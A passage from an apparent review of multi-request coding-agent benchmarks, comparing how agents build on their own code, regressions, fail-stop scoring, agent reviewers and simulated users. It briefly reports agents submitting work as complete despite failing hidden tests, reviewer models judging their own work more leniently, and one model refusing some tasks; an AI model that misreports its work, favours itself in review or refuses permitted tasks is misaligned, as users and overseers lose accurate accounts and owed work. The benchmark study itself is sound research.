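The paper also reports that 57% of failed requests were solvable from the reference state, but this is not the share of failures that the agent's earlier code caused. The calculation covers 21,234 failures, although 13 agents with four attempts at 227 requests can produce at most 11,804 results. The count must include repeated records from runs that broke off and resumed. It must also include requests that the agent never received because its attempt had already ended, since it lists 2,931 failures at request 7 and only 886 at request 1. The SR result for a request that the agent never received can't explain what went wrong earlier. The 57% is also close to the 13 agents' average SR of 51%.

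Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, directly compared how well agents build on their own code and on developers' code. They used 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects, and agents made the same second and third changes from each starting point. Agents fulfilled the new request 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. But there was no measurable disadvantage when the agent's starting code had already passed all earlier tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also finds that agent code that passes its tests is nearly as good a base as human code.

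In EvoCode-Bench, an agent receives the next request only if its code has passed every test so far. Its code should then be about as good a starting point as the reference solution, and most of the gap would come from having to succeed many times in a row. Hidden flaws like the character-counting shortcut in the monthly totals would be fairly rare. This is uncertain because Pan and colleagues used small changes (a median of 17 lines), and results could differ on a long task with many reversals.

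### Early failures and late failures

Shen and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each failure in the multi-request runs, then checked the labels by hand. In each of the weak, middle and strong groups of agents, 87–90% of failures came from an unmet requirement. The groups differed more in when they failed. In the weak group, 57% of failed attempts ended in the first fifth of the task, compared with 29% in the middle group and 14% in the strong group.

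Strong agents therefore reach more of the requests that revise earlier work, where other kinds of failure appear. On conflict requests, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent should have removed, such as a leftover `blake2b` field. Regressions caused 11.2% of failures on corrections and 2.4% on extensions. The paper notes that weak agents might make the same mistakes if they got that far.

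*RepoTrace* gives an example of a regression in a nine-request task. Request 6 added a `schedule` command to a tool called JobForge, and request 7 added a `critical` command. While adding `critical`, the agent changed the code that directs each command to its function and dropped the call for `schedule`, so `schedule` stopped working.

The failure labels don't support the claim in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that regressions are the real bottleneck. Among the strongest agents, regressions made up 35% of failures at request 2, but that is only six of 17 cases. The post also reports that agents more than doubled their success by tracking requirements in a document, but the document was part of the task. Agents averaged an MT@4 of 50.1 on the four tasks that came with one and about 21 on the others. With so few tasks, these four may simply have been easier.

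### Few long tasks and a strict stop

Only 17 of the 26 tasks have an eighth request, five have a tenth and two have a fifteenth, which makes the later success rates hard to interpret. With fail-stop scoring, the rate on a fixed set of tasks can never rise, but the reported rate rises from 15.8% at request 8 to 17.3% at request 9 because five tasks end at request 8. The change in tasks may also explain part of the drop to 7.7% at request 10. Shen and colleagues advise caution about these figures and say the benchmark is small because it takes so much work and computation. Engineers write each task's requests, reference solutions and tests, and the multi-request runs alone used 24.4 billion tokens.

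EvoCode-Bench uses fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at the first failure. The paper also considers letting agents continue, but a later failure could then come from the new request or from the existing damage, and the score wouldn't show which. Another option was to replace the failed work with the reference solution, but then the agent would be building on code it hadn't written. The paper acknowledges that fail-stop scoring may underestimate agents that could recover, and recommends a separate test for recovery.

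Fail-stop scoring is a reasonable way to find where a program first breaks, but it is a very strict measure of how useful an agent is. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code passed 91% of the individual test cases but fewer than half of the requests. It ended 11 of the 26 tasks with every test passing, but it had passed every request along the way in only five of them. In the other six, it must have repaired an earlier fault, or a later request must have withdrawn the requirement it had failed. Fail-stop scoring would not have counted any of these six as completed.

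*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) treats the stopping rule as an assumption about the user's patience. Its agents extend 32 web applications over ten requests each and always continue after a failure. *EvoWeb* scores each request from 0 to 1, then calculates how much a user with tolerance t would have received if they had left after the first request that scored below t. A user with t = 1 leaves after any fault, as in EvoCode-Bench, and a user with t = 0 never leaves. The final score averages over all values of t.

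Claude Fable 5 led the closed models at every tolerance, and the gap between strong and weak models remained, although some models with similar scores changed places. The stopping rule therefore affects the models' scores more than their ranking.

### FeatureArc: newer agents on features from real projects

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the pattern holds for newer agents. It divides 73 features from the histories of 53 projects into 2 to 10 requests each, with an average of 3.6. In one task, the first request is for a function that starts a job, the second is for another function that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third is for a way for users to supply files. The agent keeps its files and conversation, as in EvoCode-Bench, but it isn't told whether its work has passed, and it gets the next request either way. After the last request,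 further tests check the whole feature.

The ten agents together passed 62.7% of the first requests but still completed only 28.5% of the features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra, with 67.1% and 37.0%. Agents completed 44.4% of the features with two requests and 1.5% of those with five or more. Rankings again changed little, with a correlation of 0.87 between success on the first request and on the whole feature.

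FeatureArc has no runs from a reference state, so it doesn't show how agents would have done with correct code, but it does allow a comparison between requests that follow a success and those that follow a failure. When all earlier requests had passed, agents passed the next one in 67–78% of cases, with no downward trend over the task. They delivered the new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after a passed request and in 22.6% after a failed one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because weaker agents fail more often to begin with. But in 72.9% of the later failures, a fault from an earlier request was at least part of the cause.

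Regressions were uncommon here too. Only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature had broken something that worked before. These results agree with Pan and colleagues' finding that agents can build on their own code when it works, and that most problems come from undetected faults.

FeatureArc also shows why the final tests need to cover the whole feature. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last request, 69 failed the tests for the complete feature.

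Agents rarely recovered from a failed request. Of the 525 runs with at least one failure, only 14 ended with a complete feature, so stopping at the first failure would have changed few results, at least in a setting where no user reports faults. In 94.9% of the requests that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them.

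## BOBA-Bench: twenty requests in a row without a verdict

In BOBA-Bench, an agent works on one project through twenty requests and never learns whether any of its work was correct. Shen and colleagues end an attempt at its first failure, but BOBA-Bench sends the next request regardless, and the agent has to continue from whatever it left behind. Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon introduced the benchmark in November 2026 in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They wanted to find out whether agents do badly over many requests because they write code that is hard to extend or because they make mistakes that nobody catches.

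### Chains from project histories

The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta made each request from a stretch of consecutive commits (recorded changes) that altered both the program and its tests and included at least one fail-to-pass test. Language models, mainly Claude, wrote the request descriptions from the tests, commit messages and linked discussions, without seeing the developers' solution. Three models from different companies then had to accept the same version as detailed enough. The median request changes 73 lines, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified.

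Each request opens a new conversation. The agent gets the description and the project as it left it, including its own commit history, but not the earlier requests. It doesn't know that the request is part of a chain, and its instructions forbid modifying tests.

After each submission, a separate container runs cumulative tests, which also cover the original project. The agent sees neither the tests nor the results.

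### Three completion rates

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The table shows their results in percent:

| Model | Single requests on developers' code | Requests completed within chains | Chains complete at the end | Chains without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 75.2 | 53.2 | 38.7 |
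| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 38.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7 | 73.9 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4 | 74.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 71.8 | 45.2 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's main finding is that agents complete about 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. The 95% figure covers only points in a chain that the agent could also reach with correct code of its own, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest requests.

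In the figures for requests within chains, 66–84%, a request counts as incomplete as long as any earlier request's tests still fail. An agent that misses the fifth request, never repairs it, and handles the other nineteen perfectly gets credit for only four requests out of twenty. In the first attempts, agents caused a new failure in just 8.6% of requests. In another 18.3%, the only problem was an older fault.

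A chain is complete if the finished project passes every test still in force, even if something broke along the way. The stricter standard in the last column requires that every request pass its own tests on submission and that no working behaviour ever break.

### How small failure rates add up

If an agent that has made no mistake so far fails its next request with probability h, its chance of getting through all twenty without a failure is

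(1 − h)^20.

This is 54% when h is 3% and 29% when h is 6%. The ten models' actual failure rates are roughly between 3% and 6%, and the formula predicts their share of flawless first attempts to within three percentage points.

By the same calculation, an agent that completes 95% of requests, each independently of the others, has a 36% chance of completing twenty in a row. Like the gap in EvoCode-Bench, the headline fall from 95% to 51% could therefore occur even if earlier mistakes did no harm. The models do better than 36% partly because they sometimes repair a fault later, usually within one or two requests. Of the 1,697 first attempts in which something failed, 360 ended with every test passing. Recovery was much rarer in FeatureArc, though its tasks are much shorter.

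Among chains with no failure so far, the failure rate rose from an average of 3.7% in the first five requests to 5.3% in the last five. Later requests may be harder, and there is more existing behaviour to break. Failures also tended to cluster on particular requests rather than occur at random. When two models both failed in the same chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% expected if the positions were independent.

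### Breaking their own earlier work

About 44% of first failures included a regression, and most of these regressions broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only older tests failed.

One example comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 adds three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`, must turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9 requires all three to work together on one function, with `@app.command` completing the registration, but doesn't specify what happens when a decorator appears alone.

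GPT-5.6 Sol, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it ought to preserve. The previous commit, its own work on request 8, had only just added the decorators, so the model concluded that there was nothing to preserve. In its new version, a lone `@app.argument` no longer creates a command. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Five of the ten models got request 9 right on their first attempt.

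An agent that still had request 8 in its conversation might not have made this mistake. Cuadron and Gupta also ran some models in one continuous conversation per chain, and the models did much better. Claude Fable 5 passed every request on submission in 65.7% of the chains, compared with 36.4% of its first attempts with new conversations. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 52.1% and 36.1%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol 43.9% and 32.5%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that scores from the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, and some settings differed. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a good part of the failures in the main results happened because the agent no longer had earlier requests in its conversation.

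Agents ran their own tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run lowered the chance of a failure only from 8.6% to 8.3%. An agent that has misunderstood a request tends to test for the wrong behavior.

The ban on modifying tests may also make the benchmark harder than ordinary development, where each change usually comes with tests that the next programmer can use. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta added the developers' tests for earlier requests to the project. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been failing only about 5–7% of the time. The tests also revealed some names and conventions that the next request relied on, so only part of the gain came from protection against regressions. A gain of this size would still make a large difference over twenty requests.

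### Who wrote the code and whether it works

To separate authorship from correctness, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by developers and the other by the agent itself, retrying up to a set limit to pass the tests for each earlier request. Across eleven models, agents did on average only 1 point worse on their own code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better.

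This comparison slightly favours agent code. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They had a good reason, since these tests depended on details of the developers' solution that weren't in the requests. But dropping chains because of this result also removes cases in which agent code was the worse base.

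Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger difference. Their method, CodeThread, takes an ordinary repair task, empties the functions that the repair would change, and has an agent rewrite them. The agent then attempts the original repair twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the developers' code. Across four models, four benchmarks and 1,377 tasks, the share of tasks resolved was on average about 4 percentage points lower on agent code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Agents did better on agent code in three of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark.

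Both studies used only agent code that had passed its tests, but the tests were not equally thorough. By Cuadron and Gupta's count, only 49% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks have any pass-to-pass tests. If CodeThread relied on the same lists, no tests checked that the rewritten functions worked in the other half. This could help explain why the average drop was larger on SWE-bench Pro (nearly 7 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (about 4).

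Patel and colleagues also examined the cases in which the repair succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Common measures of code complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors, some of which were probably faults that the tests had missed. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because working agent code can be a good base even though passing a few tests is weak evidence that the code works. CodeThread's use of older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, may also explain some of the gap between their results.

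### What an unnoticed fault does

The next experiment started from cases in which an agent had submitted a request as finished although its code failed the hidden tests. The agent then received the following request with no mention of the failure, and Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the new request's own tests. Across five models, the failure rate averaged 18 percentage points higher than after a request the agent had completed correctly.

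Part of this increase has nothing to do with the fault, because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. As a control, three models attempted the same requests from the developers' code, in which the previous request worked. The table shows how often they failed, in percent:

| Model | After a correct request | After an unnoticed fault | The same requests on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
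| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |

Harder requests explain between a third and a half of the increase for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of it for Kimi K3. The remaining difference is 9 to 19 points, although the one for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. Puzzlingly, the difference was about as large for requests that didn't touch the faulty code. Those samples were small, but the result leaves some doubt about how the fault causes harm.

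The main runs show a similar pattern. Averaged over the ten models, agents failed 6.5% of requests when no earlier fault was open, 12% with one open fault, 18% with two and 26% with three or more. These figures do not control for difficulty, and chains with several faults are often hard.

Faults therefore seem to lead to further faults, but this explains little of the 51%, because a chain with an unrepaired fault is incomplete however well the later requests go. The extra failures mainly determine how broken the project is by the end.

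### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could review each change before the next request arrives. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 faulty submissions from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct solution by the same model to the same request. All ten models then judged all 2,180 submissions without knowing which model had written each one. The judges could write and run their own tests.

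The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were too lenient and accepted 77–95% of the faulty submissions. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. They were much more lenient toward their own work, even though it was anonymous.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected at most 23% of faulty submissions and 8% of correct ones. In practice, most submissions would be correct. At the average fault rate in the chains, 86 of every 1,000 submissions would be faulty, and the model would catch about 20 of them while rejecting about 71 correct ones.

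Reviewing was hard because the author of each faulty submission had already missed the fault. Some of these submissions may not have been faulty. When a model re-examined disputed failures from the main runs, it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures (17%) to the hidden tests. A reviewer who accepts such a submission may be correct that it meets the request, even though it fails the hidden tests.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, partly because the best ones resolved more than 70% of SWE-bench tasks by late 2025. The review experiment suggests that this is weak evidence, because the same models complete most single requests but can barely tell a correct solution from a faulty one.

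### One message after a failure

Cuadron and Gupta then added minimal feedback. When the hidden tests failed after a request, the agent got that request again in a new conversation, along with a message that verification had failed. The agent had one chance to repair the work before the next request.

With one attempt per chain, the average completion rate rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, from 46.4% to 68.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1 point. But the share of chains with a regression also rose, from 35% to 41%. The agent had to change code without remembering why it had written it that way, so it sometimes broke something else.

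The conversation seems to matter here too. In the runs with one continuous conversation, the same message and a single repair raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 44% to 59%. That rate uses a different standard, but the gain is much larger than 1 point. After a successful repair in those runs, agents also failed the next request about as rarely as after correct work, perhaps partly because the faults they managed to repair were the easier ones.

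More specific feedback led to more repairs. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the names of the failing tests, it repaired 44.5% of its faults in one round. With only the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in four. Few users could name a failing test, but they can often describe what went wrong, as the simulated users in FeatureLoop do.

The message in this experiment is also more reliable than a real user's feedback, because it comes from the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much errors matter by having the checker reject some correct work at random in the continuous conversations. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate was 49% without a checker and 64% with a perfect one. It stayed at 64% when the checker rejected a tenth of correct submissions, and fell to 53% when the checker rejected half. Occasional false rejections therefore have little effect on completion, but each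 one adds an unnecessary round of work.

### SWE-Milestone and accumulated regressions

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, also carry failed work forward. The machine-learning conference ICML lists their paper as *EvoClaw*, although the abstract there already uses the name SWE-Milestone, so EvoClaw was probably the earlier title. (This is not the Deng of SWE-bench Pro.)

SWE-Milestone has 98 tasks, called milestones, from seven well-known projects in five programming languages. Each milestone groups related commits into one larger change. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on, even if those submissions don't work.

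The score combines two measures. If a milestone has R new tests, and the agent makes F of them pass but breaks B existing ones, then

recall = F / R

precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent passes 16 of 20 new tests and breaks 33 old ones. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 17/50, or 0.34, and its score is 0.48. If it breaks 500 old tests, the score falls to 0.06. An agent can easily break that many, because a milestone averages 17 new tests and more than 6,000 existing ones, and a single fault in a central file can break hundreds.

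Agents scored above 80% on milestones that started from the developers' code. When they had to continue from their own code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.0%, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while regressions accumulated. This agrees with BOBA-Bench, where regressions were the most common first failure. But SWE-Milestone carries working and faulty code forward together, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from building on agent code as such. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. If a broken test counts again at every later milestone until the agent makes it pass, as the definitions suggest, one early fault can lower many scores. The figures for requests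 completed within BOBA-Bench's chains have the same problem.

### Small projects and loose chains

BOBA-Bench has far more projects than SWE-Milestone, but they are much smaller and all in Python. The median project had 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain, about a thousandth of the average in SWE-bench. An agent can read a project of that size in full before each request, but it couldn't do that with a large company's codebase, so forgetting earlier requests might do more harm there.

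No person has yet reviewed the descriptions that models wrote and checked, although Cuadron and Gupta have prepared such a review. For about a fifth of the descriptions, neither of the two models that tried them in advance found a solution. Most chains are still possible, since all ten models failed all eight attempts on only 19 of the 280.

Memorisation is another possible problem, because nearly all the code is older than the models. When given the start of a change, three Claude models (including the leader, Claude Opus 5.5) reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14–19% of cases. They didn't complete measurably more chains in the projects they remembered, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a difference of ten points or more.

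About 73% of the requests in a chain use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced, but only 29% use one from the request just before. In the median chain, the longest series of requests that build on one another in this way has six steps. A fault may therefore do more damage in a project where each request depends directly on the last than it does in BOBA-Bench.

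## FeatureLoop and UserSWE: users who add requirements and report faults

In BOBA-Bench's main runs, nobody tries the software between requests, so a fault stays in the project until the agent notices it. FeatureLoop and UserSWE, two benchmarks from October 2026, add a simulated user who responds to each version of the agent's work. FeatureLoop measures how much this user's fault reports help, and UserSWE also varies how well the user describes the faults.

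### One goal, requested in three ways

Feng and colleagues built FeatureLoop's 61 tasks from public feature requests in 34 open-source projects. Each task has between two and eight stages. One of the longer ones extends Excalidraw, a drawing program that runs in a web browser:

1. Selecting a shape offers a "Grow" menu.
2. The menu can create a second shape, with an arrow attached to both.
3. The arrow finds a new route when the user drags either shape.
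4. A shape can change its type and keep its text, style and arrows.
5. Shapes can have blur effects, which must also appear in exported images.
6. A shape can act as a mask for the content above it, and this must work together with everything else.

Requirements in FeatureLoop only accumulate, so an agent never has to find and remove behaviour that the user no longer wants, whereas a user in EvoCode-Bench can reverse an earlier decision. FeatureLoop runs cumulative tests after each stage, and these also cover the project's original behaviour.

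Twelve models attempted every task in three ways. They always used Claude Code and started from the same version of the project:

- **Everything at once.** The agent gets the full specification and works on it in one session.
- **Staged requests.** The user sends one request per stage, and the agent keeps its files and the conversation. The user never mentions faults.
- **Staged requests with fault reports.** If the tests fail, the user describes up to two visible problems, for example that a blur is missing from an exported image. The agent gets at most two corrections per stage, and then the next request arrives whether or not the work is fixed.

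Another model, Hy4-Preview, writes the user's messages from the failed tests without revealing the tests. It is also one of the twelve models being evaluated, which isn't ideal, although the tests determine what it can report.

The table shows results for eight of the models, in percent. The first three columns give completed tasks, and the last two come from the runs with fault reports:

| Model | Everything at once | Staged requests | With fault reports | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements that later failed |
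|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 | 24.7 | 28.3 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
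| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 15.4 | 11.4 |

### Why completion rises

Staged requests raised the average completion rate from 40.3% to 51.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Laban and colleagues' finding that models did worse when information arrived in pieces, because each request in FeatureLoop asks for something usable and the agent can run its code. The agent also responds again at each stage. Average token use rose from 6.9 million to 12.1 million per run, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. An agent given the full specification and then a few prompts to keep going might do just as well, but FeatureLoop has no such runs.

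The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent's own earlier code makes later stages harder, because FeatureLoop, unlike EvoCode-Bench and BOBA-Bench, has no runs that start a later stage from correct code. Its three kinds of run differ only in when the user states the requirements and whether the user comes back with complaints. Feng and colleagues have a correct solution for every stage, so someone could add such runs.

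Fault reports raised completion further, to 64.1%, and the gain comes from runs in which the user reported a fault. Of the 732 runs with reports enabled, 369 (50.4%) never triggered one, and all of these ended with a complete result. That share is close to the 51.6% completion rate for staged requests alone. The user reported at least one fault in the other 363 runs, and 100 of those ended with a complete result.

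It is less clear whether the content of the reports mattered or only the chance to try again. In BOBA-Bench, a bare message that verification had failed raised completion by 8 points. Feng and colleagues didn't test such a message, and their agents used 47% more tokens when reports were enabled.

### Most faults survive two corrections

When a stage failed its tests and the user reported a fault, the agent got the stage fully working within two corrections in only 15.4% of cases (113 of 733). The first correction produced 95 of these repairs and the second produced 18.

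This figure somewhat understates how well agents repair faults, because a stage counts as repaired only if all earlier requirements work too. One unrepaired fault can therefore cause a failure at every later stage. In one run, Grok 4.6 introduced an error at the second stage of a chat application that stopped the program from working, then added features for four more stages without fixing it. Nearly half of the 733 failed stages come from nine TypeScript tasks, where agents repaired 4%. In the other tasks they repaired 26%, which is still low for faults that a user has just pointed out.

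Agents also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had passed once and were retested at a later stage. Grok 4.6 had the largest gain from fault reports and the highest share of repaired stages, but it also broke the most. GPT-6 Astra broke none of the 57 requirements in its sample. Models with the same completion rate can therefore be quite different to work with. The two DeepSeek Flash models each completed 43 tasks, but V4 repaired twice the share of failed stages that V4.1 did and broke ten times the share of working requirements.

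Feng and colleagues examined all 263 failed runs and found that in 75% of them the agent had skipped a relevant check or checked the wrong thing. In one case, an agent tested an internal function for merging data and found that it worked, but the live program still used the old code. This helps explain why agents in BOBA-Bench that had just passed their own tests failed almost as often as usual.

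FeatureLoop also has a score that rewards early success. A stage earns 1 if it works before the user asks for it, or on the first response to the opening request. It earns 0.5 if it works right after a later request, and each correction multiplies the stage's credit by 0.4. The task's score is the geometric mean over its stages, or 0 if the final result is incomplete. An agent that does everything right the first time on a two-stage task therefore gets √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71, unless it anticipated the second request. Feng and colleagues label 85 of the 147 later requirements as introducing a new direction or depending on information that the agent couldn't have had earlier. The top score of 46.5%, by GPT-6 Astra, thus partly reflects a penalty for not meeting requirements that the agent couldn't have predicted.

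Of FeatureLoop's 61 tasks, 33 have only two stages, and some later requests have little to do with earlier ones. One task combines checks on a web server's modules with a function for displaying durations. In such a task, a poor decision at the first stage can hardly affect the second.

### UserSWE and the user who guesses wrong

The user in FeatureLoop always describes a real fault. Real users also give vague descriptions and suggest wrong causes, and *UserSWE* simulates such users in 72 bug-fixing and feature tasks from 42 projects. Fifty of the tasks come from existing single-request benchmarks. Each of the other 22 consists of two linked issues from a project's history, and the user brings up the second only after the agent has fixed the first.

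For each task, the makers prepare a set of facts that includes a clear and a vague description of the symptom, and a correct and a wrong idea about its cause. The simulated user may draw only on these facts, which must not contain any name that the reference solution introduces. What the user reveals next depends on the agent's progress. If the agent asks a direct question, the user answers that first. Otherwise the user mentions the most serious visible failure, then gaps in the main functions, and finally rare cases.

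The user's manner varies separately. Suppose a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear user says that the dates are one day early, while a vague user says only that the export looks off. Either may offer no explanation, correctly suspect the time zone, or wrongly blame the template. Some users who are wrong change their minds when the agent gives a good argument, and others insist until they see evidence such as a test result. These combinations make eight personas.

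To find out how often each persona occurs, the makers had a language model label 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and kept those that changed code. They also measured how users shift from one persona to another during a session. For each task, a program uses these frequencies to draw a sequence of personas in advance, so every agent gets the same sequence.

### How tests and two judges decide

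Tests run after every turn (one user message and the agent's response). A judge model then interprets the results and writes the user's next message. A reviewer model from another company can rewrite both the interpretation and the message before they take effect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap these two roles between tasks.

The tests determine the final result, with one exception. If a correct solution fails only because it uses a different function name, as in the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, the judge can propose a modified test. This test must pass on the agent's code and fail on the original code, without any regressions, and the reviewer must agree that it still checks the same behaviour. In one case, an agent wrote a correct function for estimating a battery's charge but gave it a different name, and the modified test accepted it. About half of these proposals succeeded.

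The second judge was clearly useful, since it rewrote 40.9% of all decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol was a much stricter reviewer than Claude Opus 5, rewriting 62% of the decisions it reviewed compared with 25%. Both models are among the eleven under test, and Claude Opus 5 finished first. The tests limit how far a judge could favour its own work, but the judges also write the user's messages, and *UserSWE* reports no runs with other judges to show whether this affects the results.

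### The score and the changing leader

If K is the maximum number of turns and k the number an agent used, a completed task earns

(K + 1 − k) / K,

and an unfinished task earns 0. With a limit of eight turns, success at the third turn earns 6/8, or 0.75. This limit applies only to the 22 tasks with two issues. The others stop after five turns, so success at the third earns 3/5, or 0.6. A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code, for instance because it asks a question, counts as half a turn.

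The table shows the share of tasks that five of the agents had completed within a given number of turns, in percent, and their average score:

| Model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
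| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 51.4 | 56.9 | 0.391 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Claude Opus 5 from the second turn to the sixth, and GPT-6 Astra after eight. *UserSWE* concludes that single-turn results aren't enough to describe how well an agent works with a user. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 12.5% to the top supports this, but it finishes only one task ahead of Claude Opus 5. Only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents differ in tasks completed by the end by more than chance would explain. Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, which count as failures.

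The one-turn column understates what the agents can do. No agent can complete a two-issue task in one turn, so the highest possible value in that column is 69.4%.

The number of turns also depends on how soon the user states the requirement that the tests check. In one task, the user first asked for a way to get a generated date as text, and the agent added an option for this. The user then asked to choose the format, and the agent added that too. The user didn't mention until the third message that calls with a parameter named `pattern` still failed. The agent did what the user asked each time, but it scored lower than an agent that happened to choose `pattern` at the start.

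UserSWE has at most two issues per task and lists longer development as future work. It therefore mainly tests how agents handle unclear requests, and provides little evidence about how a codebase holds up over many changes.

### Recorded sessions

Wu and colleagues based SWE-Together on recorded conversations instead of general patterns. They reduced 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks in which they could restore the project and judge the outcome.

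They also count how often the simulated user has to correct the agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint of doubt as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections on average, while MiniMax 2.7 completed 40% and needed 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between completion and corrections was −0.92. This suggests that better agents also need less supervision, but part of the correlation is expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct and also tends to end with a worse result.

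A language model grades the final code against a list of goals, because Wu and colleagues found fixed tests too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others. Only 78% of the original solutions pass this grading. About a third of the goals they miss concern the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which no code could meet. The completion rates are therefore probably too low, though the same goals apply to every model.

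*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instead turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations in which the requirements emerge gradually. According to *UserSWE*, the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* always talks like the same terse senior developer.

### Users who edit the code

In all these benchmarks the user only sends messages, but developers also edit the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user edits in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Its benchmark tests how agents cope when such an edit is wrong.

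Suppose an agent is fixing the late-evening dates in the invoice export, and the user changes `format_date` to subtract five hours and says this should help. The agent has to notice that the edit breaks the due dates. Tan and colleagues had a model write small edits of this kind for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaging seven changed lines. They kept an edit only if the hidden tests failed both with the edit alone and with the edit plus the reference solution, so an agent can't pass just by adding the right fix on top. The program tries to apply the edit when the agent opens the relevant code, and may try up to three times.

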